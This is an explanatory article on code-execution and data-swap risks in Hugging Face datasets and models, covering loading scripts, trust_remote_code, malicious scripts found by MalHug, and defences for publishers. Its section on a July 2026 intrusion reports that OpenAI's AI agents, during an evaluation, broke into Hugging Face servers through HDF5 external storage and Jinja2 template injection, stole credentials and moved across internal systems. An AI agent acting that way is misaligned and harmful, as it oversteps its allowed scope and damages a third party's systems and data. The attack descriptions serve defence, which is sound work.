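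An attacker with write access to a repository of CSV files could presumably have added a Python file with the right name, and the next person to load the dataset would have run it. Users who had chosen a dataset because it contained no code were therefore exposed too.

Hugging Face's README advised users to check the script and pin the revision. This worked only if they did both, since pinning an unread script ensures only that the same unknown program runs every time. Probably few people read the code of every dataset they tried, and those who did had to know enough Python to recognise an attack.

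Following both pieces of advice might not protect a user if the script downloaded files from other websites, because the commit hash doesn't cover those files. Models have a similar problem. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined the custom code in 36,697 model repositories on the Hub, using Bandit and other tools. Bandit gave 3,803 warnings about unpinned downloads from the Hub. A user who pins one of the flagged repositories may still receive an unpinned file through its code.

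### Hugging Face stops running scripts itself

The Hub had to build a dataset before it could display the rows on the dataset's page, so it ran publishers' loading scripts on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face stopped doing this in early 2024 or shortly before. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, a publisher complained that the dataset viewer had worked the day before, and Hugging Face replied that it had disabled the viewer for datasets with scripts "because some people were abusing it".

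The reply doesn't say what the abuse was. It could have been anything from using the servers for free computing to trying to break into them. Either would have been easy, since anyone with an account could upload a script.

Some publishers hoped for a compromise. In *Dataset Viewer issue* (mikolaj-p), the publisher of a speech dataset asks which Python features to avoid so that the viewer will accept the script. The reply was that the viewer no longer supported scripts at all. Ending support was probably the right decision, because it's very difficult to check automatically whether a program is harmless.

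But Hugging Face offered exceptions, inviting the owners of datasets with more than 100 likes or downloads to ask to join an allowlist. That limited the disruption, but the owner of an approved dataset could presumably still edit the script afterwards.

The first publisher in the thread had also noticed that `load_dataset` still worked. Hugging Face had stopped running these scripts on its own machines, but its library still ran them on users' machines. There were good reasons to change the library more slowly, since a training program that stops working is a much bigger problem than a missing preview. But users had at least as much reason to worry as Hugging Face did, because they were running the same code, often on machines that held their own passwords and research data.

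### How many scripts were malicious?

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) published the best measurement from this period in *Models Are Codes*. They built MalHug, which detects malicious code in models and datasets, and ran it for more than three months on a copy of the Hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In July 2024 the copy held 176,386 datasets, of which 6,578 (3.7%) had loading scripts. MalHug found nine malicious scripts, about one in 730.

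MalHug examined scripts without running them. It first extracted each dataset's script and compared its imports and function calls with a list of risky ones, such as functions that run system commands or open network connections. Many of the matches were harmless. For example, the scripts used `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name and can give access to dangerous functions, 456 times, but the researchers found no malicious uses. Harmless scripts also often call network functions, because downloading data was one of their main purposes.

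MalHug then used taint analysis to trace how information moved through the suspicious code. Reading an environment variable or sending a web request may be harmless on its own, but a script that puts the variable's value in the request may be sending somebody's access token to a stranger. MalHug also searched for text patterns typical of malicious commands, and experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

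The paper describes two of the nine scripts in detail. One, in the repository `Besthpz/best`, closed the user's Chrome browser, decrypted the saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server. The other, in `Yash2998db/stan_small`, collected the user's name, operating system details and a list of running programs, and sent them to an outside address. This second script's code was in the builder's set-up function, so it ran in the third step above, before the script had fetched any data.

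Nine scripts is a small number, and some may not have been attacks. MalHug also found 91 malicious models, and the researchers judged some of the 100 findings to be demonstrations by other researchers. The script in `stan_small` could be one, since someone testing whether the method worked might collect this kind of information. It's also unclear whether anyone other than researchers loaded either dataset.

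The scan could still have missed some malicious scripts, because it didn't cover datasets with restricted access and an attacker could disguise code to avoid detection. Zhao and colleagues compared MalHug with five other scanners, including Hugging Face's own scanner for model files, and none of the five examined loading scripts.

The study shows that people used loading scripts to distribute malware, which is enough to justify removing them. It doesn't report a case in which someone replaced a harmless script with a malicious one after the dataset had gained users, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

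### The phase-out

Hugging Face removed scripts from the library in three steps over about a year and a half.

| Version of `datasets` | Result of loading a dataset with a script by name alone | Result with `trust_remote_code=True` |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.16.0 | The script runs | The setting doesn't exist |
| 2.16.0 (December 2023) | The Parquet export loads if possible; otherwise the script runs, with a warning | The same, without the warning |
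| 2.20.0 (June 2024) | The Parquet export loads if possible; otherwise the user has to allow the script | The script can run |
| 4.0.0 (July 2025) | An error | An error |

Version 2.16.0 introduced `trust_remote_code`, the setting by which a user allows a dataset's code to run. It defaulted to True, so it made little difference at first. Users saw a new warning that the dataset contained custom code, along with where to read that code. According to NewReleases, users who knew of the environment variable `HF_DATASETS_TRUST_REMOTE_CODE` could already turn scripts off by setting it to 0.

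The switch to the Parquet export in the same release probably protected more people than the warning did, because users didn't have to make a decision or change their code. But the Hub had to run a dataset's script to create the export, so after Hugging Face stopped running scripts, new datasets with scripts presumably didn't get an export.

**Version 2.20.0** removed the default of True for `trust_remote_code`. Hugging Face had planned to require users' permission from the next major release, 3.0.0, so the change came earlier than announced. The release notes give it one line among dozens of small fixes. For users, it was the most important of the three changes up to then, because a dataset could no longer run code on their machines unless somebody had explicitly allowed it.

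Meanwhile, Hugging Face was making it easier to do without scripts. Version 2.19.0 had added a command that converted a dataset to Parquet, and employees converted some older datasets themselves. For example, lhoestq's *Remove dataset script* removed the script from a sentiment classification dataset. In August 2024, the company removed more of its instructions for writing scripts.

Version 4.0.0, released on 9 July 2025, removed support for loading scripts. Hugging Face's notes describe the change as "Remove scripts altogether". Users who still pass `trust_remote_code=True` get a message telling them to remove it and to ask the dataset's author for a standard format. Security may not have been the only reason, since one of the developers told a user that scripts often caused errors. The change removed the most direct way for a dataset to run code, but not the only one.

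The old guide to writing loading scripts remained available after the feature was removed. A copy that lists version 4.8.4 as the latest release still includes the instruction to pass `trust_remote_code=True`.

Models still have a setting of the same name. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 1.7% of the Hub's 2.1 million model repositories. A model with a new design may need new code to run, and its weights are of little use without that code. Running a dataset's script once can turn most datasets into ordinary tables, so Hugging Face could remove code from datasets with much less disruption than it could from models.

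### Why was a consent flag a weak safeguard?

Consider what a user agreed to when they wrote this line:

```python
load_dataset("org/reviews", trust_remote_code=True)
```

They may have read the script that day and decided it was safe. But because the line names the repository without a commit hash, it also allowed every later script on "main" to run. A user who wanted to approve only a particular script had to add a full hash as well.

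People also had a strong incentive to agree. They had already chosen the dataset, the program had stopped, and the documentation described a setting that would let it continue. If they refused, they had to find another dataset or convert this one by hand. They had no intermediate option, such as letting the script read its own data files but not their passwords.

The person who gave permission to run a script often wasn't the person who ran it. In September 2024, echarlaix (2024) reversed a change that had set `trust_remote_code` to True by default in Optimum, Hugging Face's library for making models run faster, and suggested changing the dataset instead. ZeroCommand's *add trust remote code* similarly proposes an app function that takes a dataset's name and looks up its configurations, always with `trust_remote_code=True`. If the app's visitors can choose the name, one of them could enter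 a malicious dataset's name and run its script on the app's server.

Some users misunderstood the `trust_remote_code` setting. *Update openwebtext.py with trust_remote_code* (nnp2923) proposed adding the line `trust_remote_code=True` to the loading script of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. This would have had no effect, because the person loading the dataset has to give permission. Otherwise, an attacker could approve their own script by including that line.

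Siddiq and colleagues found similar confusion about models. They read more than 600 posts and pull requests that discussed the setting or its equivalent in PyTorch Hub, another source of models. Some developers thought that pinning a revision also gave permission to run code, or that giving permission also pinned a revision. Others thought they were only allowing the library to load metadata. We can't tell from these posts how common the mistakes were, because people who understand a setting have less reason to ask about it, but the name wasn't clear enough for everyone.

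The flag had one clear benefit after version 2.20.0. If an attacker added a script to a dataset that had never had one, users who hadn't set `trust_remote_code=True` would get an error or a request for permission instead of running the script. This warning could be very valuable, because an ordinary data swap wouldn't stop the user's program. But users who had added the flag to all their calls to avoid interruptions wouldn't get the warning.

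In August 2025 one user asked the developers to keep the setting, calling a default of False a "nice balance". That would have suited people who load their own scripts and have no reason to distrust them, but they can still run such code without the setting. As a user explains in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a program can call a builder class directly and use it to prepare the data. This seems better for people with their own scripts, because the code is then part of their own project, where they can read it and nobody else can change it without their knowledge.

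### What stopped working?

Some widely used datasets stopped loading in version 4.0.0, including GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In NelsonGc's discussion *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, a user asked for a version without the script, and a maintainer replied that they didn't have time to make one but would welcome a pull request. Another user then offered a Parquet version. GAIA's questions come with many kinds of attachments, including PDFs, images and spreadsheets, but a column in the library can automatically open only one kind. The Parquet version therefore kept a column of file paths so that people could fetch the originals.

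An official tutorial for Hugging Face's `transformers` library failed because it used a speech dataset with a loading script, and so did a tutorial for OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper. In September 2025, more than two months after the release, a user reported that BIGPATENT, a collection of patents and their summaries, still wouldn't load. A `datasets` developer responded by proposing an update to the repository.

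These failures were easy to notice, and the error message included the name of the script that caused them, but the workarounds were less satisfactory.

People on Hugging Face's forum often advised installing version 3.6.0 or earlier of the library, sometimes warning that the download client might need an older version too. Users who did this took on the risk of running scripts and missed later fixes to the library. The downgrade also didn't always work. One user who tried to return to 3.6.0 on the day version 4.0.0 was released got a new error in the code that handles column types. Version 4.0.0 had introduced a new type for lists, so 3.6.0 may have been unable to read information that 4.0.0 had saved.

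In *raw_datasets = load_dataset(“conll2003”)*, a user asked why adding "lhoestq/" made the error go away after they switched to `lhoestq/conll2003`, the copy of CoNLL-2003 without a script. Another user explained that `conll2003` probably led to `eriktks/conll2003`, while `lhoestq/conll2003` was a different dataset whose contents were "probably identical".

That copy belongs to one of the library's developers, so there is little reason to distrust it. But the person asking didn't realise that they had switched to a repository with a different owner. An attacker could convert a popular dataset that no longer loads, change a few hundred answers, and post the new name wherever people ask about the error. Users would welcome a working copy, and most of them couldn't easily compare it with the original.

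**Accepting a conversion.** A pull request keeps the dataset at its old address, but it leaves the owner to check a stranger's Parquet file.

To check that the new copy matches the original script's output, a user can run the script once with version 3.6.0 of the `datasets` library, on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or tokens, and compare the rows. This takes an hour or two for a small dataset. It would be more efficient for one trusted person to do this and publish the checksum than for every user to repeat the work.

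### How many datasets still have scripts?

No one appears to have published a count of loading scripts since July 2024, when Zhao and colleagues found 6,578. If all of them were still there, about 0.4% of the 1.5 million datasets that Hugging Face reported in July 2026 would have one. The current number could be lower, because owners and Hugging Face employees have converted many datasets. It could also be higher, because people could add scripts for another year before version 4.0.0, and the old guide may have led some to add them later.

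The risk to users depends on which software version they run, so a count of repositories wouldn't show how many people are still at risk. In version 4, an old script only produces an error. In versions 2.20.0 to 3.6.0, it can run if the user or their tools allow it. Before 2.20.0, it could run by default. A research group that froze its software in early 2024 to make its experiments reproducible may therefore still be running whatever script is on "main" today.

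## Can loading a dataset still run an attacker's code?

The `datasets` library stopped running loading scripts in version 4.0.0, released in July 2025. A year later, an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset to the Hub and used it to run code on Hugging Face's servers. The intruder exploited the software that reads datasets, so removing support for scripts from the library didn't prevent the attack.

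### The July 2026 intrusion

The Hub shows a dataset's rows on its page, so programs called workers on Hugging Face's servers must constantly open files from strangers. In July 2026, a malicious dataset made one of these workers run an attacker's code. The attacker then took control of the worker's host machine, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend, Hugging Face reported on 16 July. According to Fortune (2026), the attacker was a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI had been running in an internal evaluation.

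The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. On 16 July the company was still working out whether the intruder had also reached partner or customer data. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps hosted on the Hub). It also checked its published software packages and container images (ready-made software bundles for servers) and found them clean.

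The check on packages matters to people who load datasets because, if the intruder had altered the `datasets` library, anyone who installed the new version could have run the intruder's code, whichever dataset commit they had pinned.

The finding about public datasets depends on how complete Hugging Face's records are. The company used AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and outsiders can't repeat that analysis. Anyone who copied a dataset before July can at least compare that copy with the current files.

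Hugging Face says it closed both routes used to attack the worker through the dataset. It also rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what can run on its servers. Serious alerts should now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### A data file that points to other files

One of the two routes involved HDF5, a file format for large collections of numbers, such as satellite measurements. A feature called external raw storage lets an HDF5 file describe a table whose numbers are in a different file. For example, a laboratory could leave a huge instrument recording where it is and write a small HDF5 file that gives the recording's location and format. A program that opens the small file then reads the recording too.

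This is convenient if the same people control both files. But a stranger can write an HDF5 file that names a file on somebody else's computer, then get that computer to open it. In the HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*, the organisation that maintains the format sets out how this worked at Hugging Face:

1. The attacker controlled an HDF5 file in a dataset.
2. Hugging Face's processing service opened the file.
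3. The file gave the location of its data as files on the service's own machine.
4. The HDF5 library read those files, because the service had permission to read them.
5. The service returned their contents to the attacker.

One of the files held the worker's environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. They often include passwords and access tokens. The attacker also obtained the worker's source code, according to the security company Elastic.

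Security specialists call this file disclosure. The attacker could read files on the machine but couldn't yet change anything or start a program. It was still a serious breach, since a stolen token can give access to other systems. The source code may also have helped the attacker find the next weakness.

### A configuration treated as a template

The other route was through the dataset configuration, because Hugging Face's worker treated text from it as a template.

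A template is text with blanks for a program to fill in, like a form letter with a space for the customer's name. Jinja2, a popular template tool for Python, also allows small expressions in the blanks, for example to choose between two sentences or look up part of an object. This makes a Jinja2 template a kind of program, although it looks like text.

Templates are fairly safe if a service's developers write them and strangers only fill in the blanks. But a stranger who can write the template itself may be able to use its expressions to reach parts of Python unrelated to filling in text, including functions that start other programs. This is called template injection, and at Hugging Face it let the attacker run any code with the worker's permissions.

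The template let the attacker run code, while the HDF5 file only let them read files. Code execution is usually worse because it generally lets an attacker read the same files, and also change them, install programs and connect to other machines.

### Did a loading script come back?

Hugging Face's first disclosure describes "two code-execution paths": a "remote-code dataset loader" and template injection in a dataset configuration. A reader who knew about loading scripts might easily have concluded that Hugging Face was running them on its servers again, more than two years after it said it had stopped.

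The later accounts don't support this. Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to Elastic's summary of it, both attacks targeted the same loader, which followed the dataset's configuration. The HDF5 file disclosed local files, and then the template injection ran code. Heber (2026), the HDF Group's executive director, also writes that HDF5 ran none of the attacker's code, and that the code ran through a separate weakness involving Jinja2.

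The "remote-code dataset loader" was therefore most likely the route that used HDF5, and the first disclosure was wrong to describe it as code execution. Hugging Face published that disclosure within days of finding the intrusion, while it was still investigating, so some imprecision is understandable. The later version is more reliable because it is more specific and fits the HDF Group's explanation of the format.

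### Was it a flaw in HDF5?

A presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, called the first weakness "the HDF5 vulnerability". The HDF Group disagreed, pointing out that external storage is a documented feature that HDF5 has had since version 1.0.0, released in November 1998. The attacker's files were valid, and the library read them as its developers intended.

The HDF Group calls the incident a confused deputy problem, in which somebody without access to a resource tricks a program that has access into using it for them. The HDF5 library has only the permissions of the program that uses it, and Hugging Face had given its worker access to secrets while letting strangers choose the files the worker opened.

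This argument is mostly persuasive. Installing a newer version of HDF5 wouldn't have solved the problem. According to Heber, Hugging Face fixed it by changing how its own software handled external references. Calling it an HDF5 vulnerability could lead other services to wait for an update to the format when they need to change their own programs.

But the HDF Group's defence shows how easy the mistake was to make. Most people who open a data file expect to get only the data in that file. If reading software follows references to other files by default, the developers of every service have to know about an old feature that few of their users need, and remember to block it. Turning the feature off by default would protect services whose developers had never heard of external storage.

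The HDF Group partly accepts this. Heber writes that "working as designed" doesn't resolve the issue, and the organisation is developing a profile for untrusted files that would refuse access to outside files by default where appropriate. The group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* asks maintainers of other software whether their users need external storage, and which protections would work without breaking legitimate files.

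In the meantime, the organisation advises services to reject external storage unless they need it, and to limit which files a reader can open. It gives the same warning about some other HDF5 features, including plugins that the library loads at runtime and links to other HDF5 files, so a service that blocked only external storage could still have a similar problem.

### Were users of the library exposed too?

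It's unclear whether the two weaknesses also affected people who ran `load_dataset` on their own machines. The library has been able to read HDF5 files since version 4.1.0, according to NewReleases. That was the next release after the one that removed loading scripts. Earlier versions had no built-in HDF5 reader, so a plain `load_dataset` call presumably couldn't have exposed their users to the HDF5 weakness.

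There seems to be no public advisory on whether the library's reader followed references to outside files in version 4.1.0 and later, or on whether any version of the library evaluated dataset configurations as templates. Heber describes the fix as an update to Hugging Face's "dataset-processing software", which could mean the company's private service, the public library or both.

The Hub's service sent the contents of its files back to the attacker. If the library did follow external references, a user who loaded the same dataset would get the contents of their own files in a table on their computer, and the attacker would see them only if the user shared the table.

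A different flaw worked in much the same way and did affect users of the library. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, published the details on 24 July 2026. Its entry, *Datasets Path Traversal via Unsanitized file_name Metadata* (2026), describes a flaw in the builders that make a dataset from a folder of files.

Suppose `org/reviews` also contains a folder of film posters, with a metadata file that lists the name of each image in a column called `file_name`. The library found each image by joining its name to the folder's path, but it didn't check that the resulting path was still inside the folder. A malicious owner could therefore enter a name that led to another file on the user's machine.

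If the user then saved the dataset with `save_to_disk` or uploaded it with `push_to_hub`, the library put the contents of that file into the output. For example, a researcher might load the posters, remove the blurry ones and publish the rest as a new dataset, unknowingly including a file that contained one of their passwords. The attacker would have to guess where that file was and then find the new dataset.

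This flaw could expose a user's files but did not allow code execution. Its severity rating therefore lists a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. An attacker could also add such an entry in a data swap.

The flaw affected versions up to and including 5.0.0. OSV lists every release back to the very first, probably because nobody established when the flaw began. The different risks overlap in an awkward way:

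| Version of `datasets` | Loading scripts | Built-in HDF5 reader | `file_name` flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.20.0 | Can run by default | No | Listed as affected |
| 2.20.0 to 3.6.0 | Can run with the user's permission | No | Listed as affected |
| 4.0.0 | Don't run | No | Affected |
| 4.1.0 to 5.0.0 | Don't run | Yes; exposure to the July weakness unclear | Affected |
| After 5.0.0 | Don't run | Yes; exposure to the July weakness unclear | Presumably fixed |

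Users who returned to version 3.6.0 to keep an old dataset working avoided the HDF5 reader, but they kept loading scripts and the `file_name` flaw. The newest version is the best choice for most people. Whatever version they use, anyone who opens HDF5 datasets from strangers should do so on a machine or in a container that holds no passwords or tokens.

### A format without code still needs a safe reader

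The move from loading scripts to formats such as CSV and Parquet made attacks harder, because an attacker now has to find a flaw in the software that reads the files. Even when a format needs no code, that software can be unsafe on hostile input, because it may do more with a file than copy values into a table. The `file_name` flaw is the clearest example. A list of image names looks harmless, but the library used each name as a location on the user's disk. Hugging Face's worker had a similar flaw, because it treated a setting as a template.

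Readers can also have ordinary bugs in how they manage memory. An attacker may be able to exploit such a bug with a file that takes control of the program, even if the format has no feature for running code or opening other files. The HDF Group says there was no such bug in the July incident, but users can't rule one out just because a dataset is "just data".

The library keeps adding file readers. Version 5.0.0 added support for Apache Iceberg tables, TsFile data, 3D meshes and CoNLL files, according to NewReleases. The CoNLL reader can replace the kind of loading script that datasets such as CoNLL-2003 previously required. A shared reader is much safer than a separate script from each dataset owner because its developers can fix a mistake for everyone at once, but each new reader is still another program that processes files from strangers.

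A dataset's owner can also change which reader loads it. For example, `org/reviews` might contain only CSV files when a researcher first loads it, and the owner could later replace them with HDF5 files. An unpinned call would then presumably pass the new files to the HDF5 reader without asking the researcher. Pinning the earlier commit prevents this.

### Models can still come with code

Model repositories on the Hub can still contain Python files that run on a user's machine if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, as users once had to do for datasets with such files. Many training programs load a model and a dataset together, so the model's code can be a risk even to someone who has been careful about the data.

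Most models don't need their own code, because Hugging Face's `transformers` library already contains the code for common designs. A model that uses a common design needs only its weights and a settings file, so publishers add code mainly for new designs.

Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose repository contains a Python file that defines the model's configuration. When a user loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`, the `transformers` library downloads the file and runs it with the user's permissions. The library looks for files with particular names, such as those beginning with `modeling_` or `configuration_`.

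Malicious code in such a file could steal the user's tokens. It could also alter a dataset the user had already downloaded, without changing the pinned commit hash in the user's program. A checksum of the rows might reveal the change, although code running in the same program could interfere with the checksum.

The researchers consider three ways for an attacker to get malicious code to users. The attacker could copy a good model, alter its code and publish it as an improved version. The attacker could also take over a trusted account and change the original model, which closely resembles a data swap. Or the attacker could alter the files on their way to the user or in the user's cache, and the repository would still look clean.

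### How common is code in model repositories?

A study that Siddiq and colleagues published in January 2026 covers five platforms that let models run their own code when somebody loads them. The researchers listed the files in every public repository they could find and selected the repositories with a "custom_code" tag or with file names that usually indicate such code. They included every repository from OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision projects with its own loading software.

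| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Custom-code repositories with a Bandit warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | 7.70% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | 31.92% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | 6.73% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | 46.15% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | 75.00% |

Hugging Face had the smallest share of repositories with custom code, but it hosted about four-fifths of all such repositories. Some of them may not need the code. For instance, the count includes any repository with a file called `__init__.py`, which is common in Python projects and could be left over from something else.

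On the other hand, the study doesn't weight repositories by downloads, so an obscure model counts as much as DeepSeek-R1 in these percentages. If popular new models are more likely to include code, a user's chance of coming across it is higher than 1.74%, but we can't tell from these figures whether they are.

In late 2022, people created fewer than 100 repositories with custom code a month on Hugging Face. That number peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, three months before the `datasets` library stopped running scripts, and had fallen to 1,258 by August. The researchers link the peaks to major model releases, after which many people published their own adapted versions. Almost two-thirds of the models with custom code on Hugging Face generated text.

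Many repositories contain Python files that never run when somebody loads the model, such as old training scripts. To exclude these, the researchers started from the files that the loading software imports and traced which other files and functions those could call. This reduced the collection from 128,487 Python files to 67,009.

They checked the remaining files with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, which look for security weaknesses in code. They also used YARA, which searches for patterns typical of malware, with 7,657 rules from public collections.

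Most of the warnings were minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's warnings were about `assert` statements, which stop a program if an assumption is false. About 98% of CodeQL's warnings were about comparisons whose timing might reveal a secret, which seems unlikely to matter much in code for loading a model. YARA flagged 7% of the repositories with custom code, but 83% of its matches were for the signature of a 3D file format. The researchers regard YARA's results more as signs of unusual files than as evidence of malware.

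Semgrep found fewer but more serious problems, flagging 1,691 repositories on Hugging Face (4.6%). These included 1,557 risky uses of pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens it, and 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as Python code. An honest developer can use either one safely, but both are dangerous if an attacker can choose the input.

These results show that a lot of model code is careless, but not how much is malicious. A short program that steals a token could avoid all the common mistakes and get no warnings from Bandit. The tools also can't follow everything Python does at runtime, so they may have missed some code that matters.

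A Bandit warning was about four times as common on OpenCSG as on Hugging Face, but that doesn't necessarily mean OpenCSG's own users write worse code. In 2024 OpenCSG added a way to copy thousands of repositories from other sites, which the researchers think explains a jump in new repositories that August. Copies can also stay flawed after the original is fixed, because the developer who fixes the original may not fix the copy.

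The researchers also ran several scanners of the kind that Hugging Face uses to check uploads, including ClamAV and PickleScan. The scanners found nothing in the code that runs when a model loads, mostly because they are designed to examine files of saved weights. The absence of a warning on the Hub therefore doesn't prove that anyone has checked a model's Python code. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms fully isolated that code from the rest of the user's machine.

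Some developers avoid running a model's code by refusing to set `trust_remote_code=True`. In the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read, a few people had to avoid remote code because a benchmark didn't allow it. Others asked Hugging Face to add a model's code to its official libraries, which would let them load the model without trusting its publisher's files.

Some developers copied a repository and edited the code. Like pinning, this protects them from later changes to the original, but they have to maintain the copy and may miss security fixes. For most users who need a model with custom code, it's easier to read the code once, pin that commit and run it where it can't access their passwords.

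### When a tool gives permission for the user

A user can run a stranger's code without ever setting `trust_remote_code` themselves. According to the security company Mondoo, a training script in InstructLab, an open-source tool for adapting language models, always set `trust_remote_code=True` when it loaded a model from Hugging Face. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-6859.

An attacker could publish a malicious model and persuade somebody to use it with InstructLab's training, download or text-generation commands. The model's Python code would then run on that person's machine. The attacker wouldn't need an account on the machine, and the user wouldn't have to give permission, because InstructLab already allowed the code to run.

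The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, with a high impact on the confidentiality and integrity of the user's data and on the availability of the machine. The `file_name` flaw in the `datasets` library affected only confidentiality. The first flaw allows code execution while the second allows only file disclosure, a difference also present in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The attack requires the user to choose the malicious model, which makes it harder than breaking into a machine directly. But if an attacker takes over a model that an InstructLab user already uses and adds a Python file to it, the user could run that file without choosing anything new.

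InstructLab's developers may have had a harmless reason for the setting, since it lets a tool work with more models and spares users an error they may not understand. But it also removes a protection that people who use only ordinary models don't need to switch off. A better design would leave the setting off by default and let users turn it on for a particular model and commit.

Users can search a training tool's source code for `trust_remote_code=True` before they run it. The search takes a minute and would have found the line in InstructLab, but it can miss a tool that reads the value from a settings file.

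## What can hubs and publishers do that users cannot?

A user who pins a commit protects only their own training runs, and very few users pin. A publisher or a hub can protect everyone who loads a dataset, including users who don't know they can pin. Hugging Face offers some of the tools for this, but it seems to have no way to stop someone with owner access from replacing the data under an existing dataset name.

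| Measure | On the Hugging Face Hub in 2026? | Main threat it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commits | Yes | Commits under somebody else's name |
| Short-lived publishing tokens | Yes, since June | Theft of a stored token |
| DOI | Yes | Deletion or renaming of the repository |
| Webhooks | Yes, for users who set them up | Unnoticed edits and moved tags |
| Protected tags | Apparently not | A member or thief moving a release's name |
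| Unalterable releases | Apparently not | Replacement of a release, even by its owner |
| Public log of moved references | Apparently not | A swap that the attacker later reverses |
| Withdrawal notices | Apparently not | Continued use of withdrawn data |

The entries marked "apparently not" appear neither in the feature list in Hugging Face's *Team & Enterprise plans* nor among the recent additions in its *Changelog*.

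### Fixed releases

A publisher can tag each version and record its changes and commit hash in a changelog without help from the hub. For `org/reviews`, an entry might read "Version 1.1: removed 50 duplicates, corrected 12 labels", followed by the full hash. This takes a few minutes per release.

The publisher can put a commit's hash in a paper or on the project's own website. Users can then compare it with the tag's current target, which Hugging Face's Python library can list for every tag and branch. These are better places than the repository's README, which a thief with write access could edit. The publisher would also have to add the hash to the README in the next commit, because adding it to the same commit would change the README and therefore the hash.

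The publisher can also put the hash in the example code on the dataset's page. People copy that code, so many would pin the dataset without having to learn why. Of the measures here, this one probably protects the most people for the least work.

Other sites can also protect the tags themselves. In March 2022, GitHub added a setting that lets only people with "Maintain" or "Admin" permissions create or delete the tags it covers (*Tag protection rules*, 2022). Forgejo, a program for running one's own Git site, has similar rules (*Branch and tag protection*). Sites can also block force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history. DoltHub, a site for sharing versioned databases, added branch protection because collaborators with write permission could otherwise delete the history this way (DoltHub, 2022).

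On the Hugging Face Hub, anyone with write access can presumably move a tag by deleting it and creating another with the same name. HfHub, an unofficial client, has a function for each step. Protected tags would stop a thief with an ordinary member's token from doing this, but an administrator could remove the protection first.

### Signed commits

Git checks whether somebody may push to a repository, but it doesn't check the author's name on a commit. Anyone can make a commit under Elon Musk's name, as Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out. Publishers can prove that a commit is theirs by signing it with a private key kept on their computer and uploading the matching public key to their Hugging Face account. The Hub shows a "Verified" badge beside a commit if its signature matches the public key, marks it "Unverified" if it can't match the signature, and gives unsigned commits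 no label.

If every commit to `org/reviews` has had the badge for two years and a new one lacks it, somebody may have stolen a token but not the private key. A person who opens the history can see that the badge is missing, but `load_dataset` will presumably fetch the data anyway, because the download client never receives the signed commit. A thief who takes over the whole account could also add their own key and get the badge.

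The badge may be even weaker for uploads that don't go through Git. In Hugging Face's *doc-build-dev*, a dataset of documentation files, it appears beside commits from an automated account. If the Hub itself adds the signature when a program uploads files with a token, anyone with a stolen token could get the badge.

Users can check signatures with Git instead of relying on the Hub's website, but they need the publisher's public key. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user reports that Git's result can differ from the Hub's because some keys aren't publicly available. Hugging Face replied that it had discussed publishing them but had no date. Publishers can post their keys on their own websites in the meantime.

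Replacing a signing key can also make old releases lose their verified badge. Since November 2024, GitHub has kept a permanent record that it verified a commit, according to GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024). An old release therefore keeps its badge after the publisher removes the key. Hugging Face doesn't mention a similar record.

### Fewer people and programs with write access

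Tokens with write access are still easy to find. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, searched every public dataset on the Hub and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them. These included 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access and 70 with administrator rights over an organisation.

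Publishers who upload data automatically no longer have to store such a token. On 8 June 2026, Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* announced an alternative called Trusted Publishers, which also works for datasets. A publisher who prepares `org/reviews` on GitHub registers the GitHub repository with the Hub, and preferably the branch and script. Each time the script runs, GitHub issues a signed statement of where the script is running. The Hub checks the statement and returns a token that can write only to `org/reviews` and expires after an hour, according to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*.

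A thief who stole the token during the hour it works could still swap the data, but an ordinary token can sit in a public file for years. The publisher also has to protect the GitHub repository. Posit's *Trusted publishing*, which covers a similar feature on another platform, warns that anyone who can push to the authorised repository can publish. An attacker could realistically get that access, since Ayrey's search also found 223 GitHub tokens with full write access to repositories.

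Organisations can pay for further controls through the Team plan, which costs $20 per user a month. It includes resource groups, which limit members to particular repositories, and lets administrators require two-factor authentication. A volunteer project with ten members would pay $200 a month, but it could get much of the benefit for free by removing inactive members and using tokens that work for only one repository.

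### What does a DOI fix?

A DOI is a permanent identifier for citing papers and datasets, with a link that should keep working. A publisher can generate one in the dataset's settings. According to Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*, the DOI belongs to the current revision, and the publisher can generate a new one after changing the data. Once a dataset has a DOI, its owner can't delete it, rename it or change its visibility without asking Hugging Face's support staff. This should make it harder for an attacker to take over the dataset's address, because that attack only works if the owner has moved or deleted the repository.

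The lock doesn't cover the files, so the owner or someone with stolen access can still put new data on "main". Hugging Face doesn't mention any block on squashing the history, which could remove the DOI's commit. It also doesn't say whether the DOI's link opens that commit or the latest version. Even if the link opens the right commit, a reader who loads the dataset by name alone will get "main".

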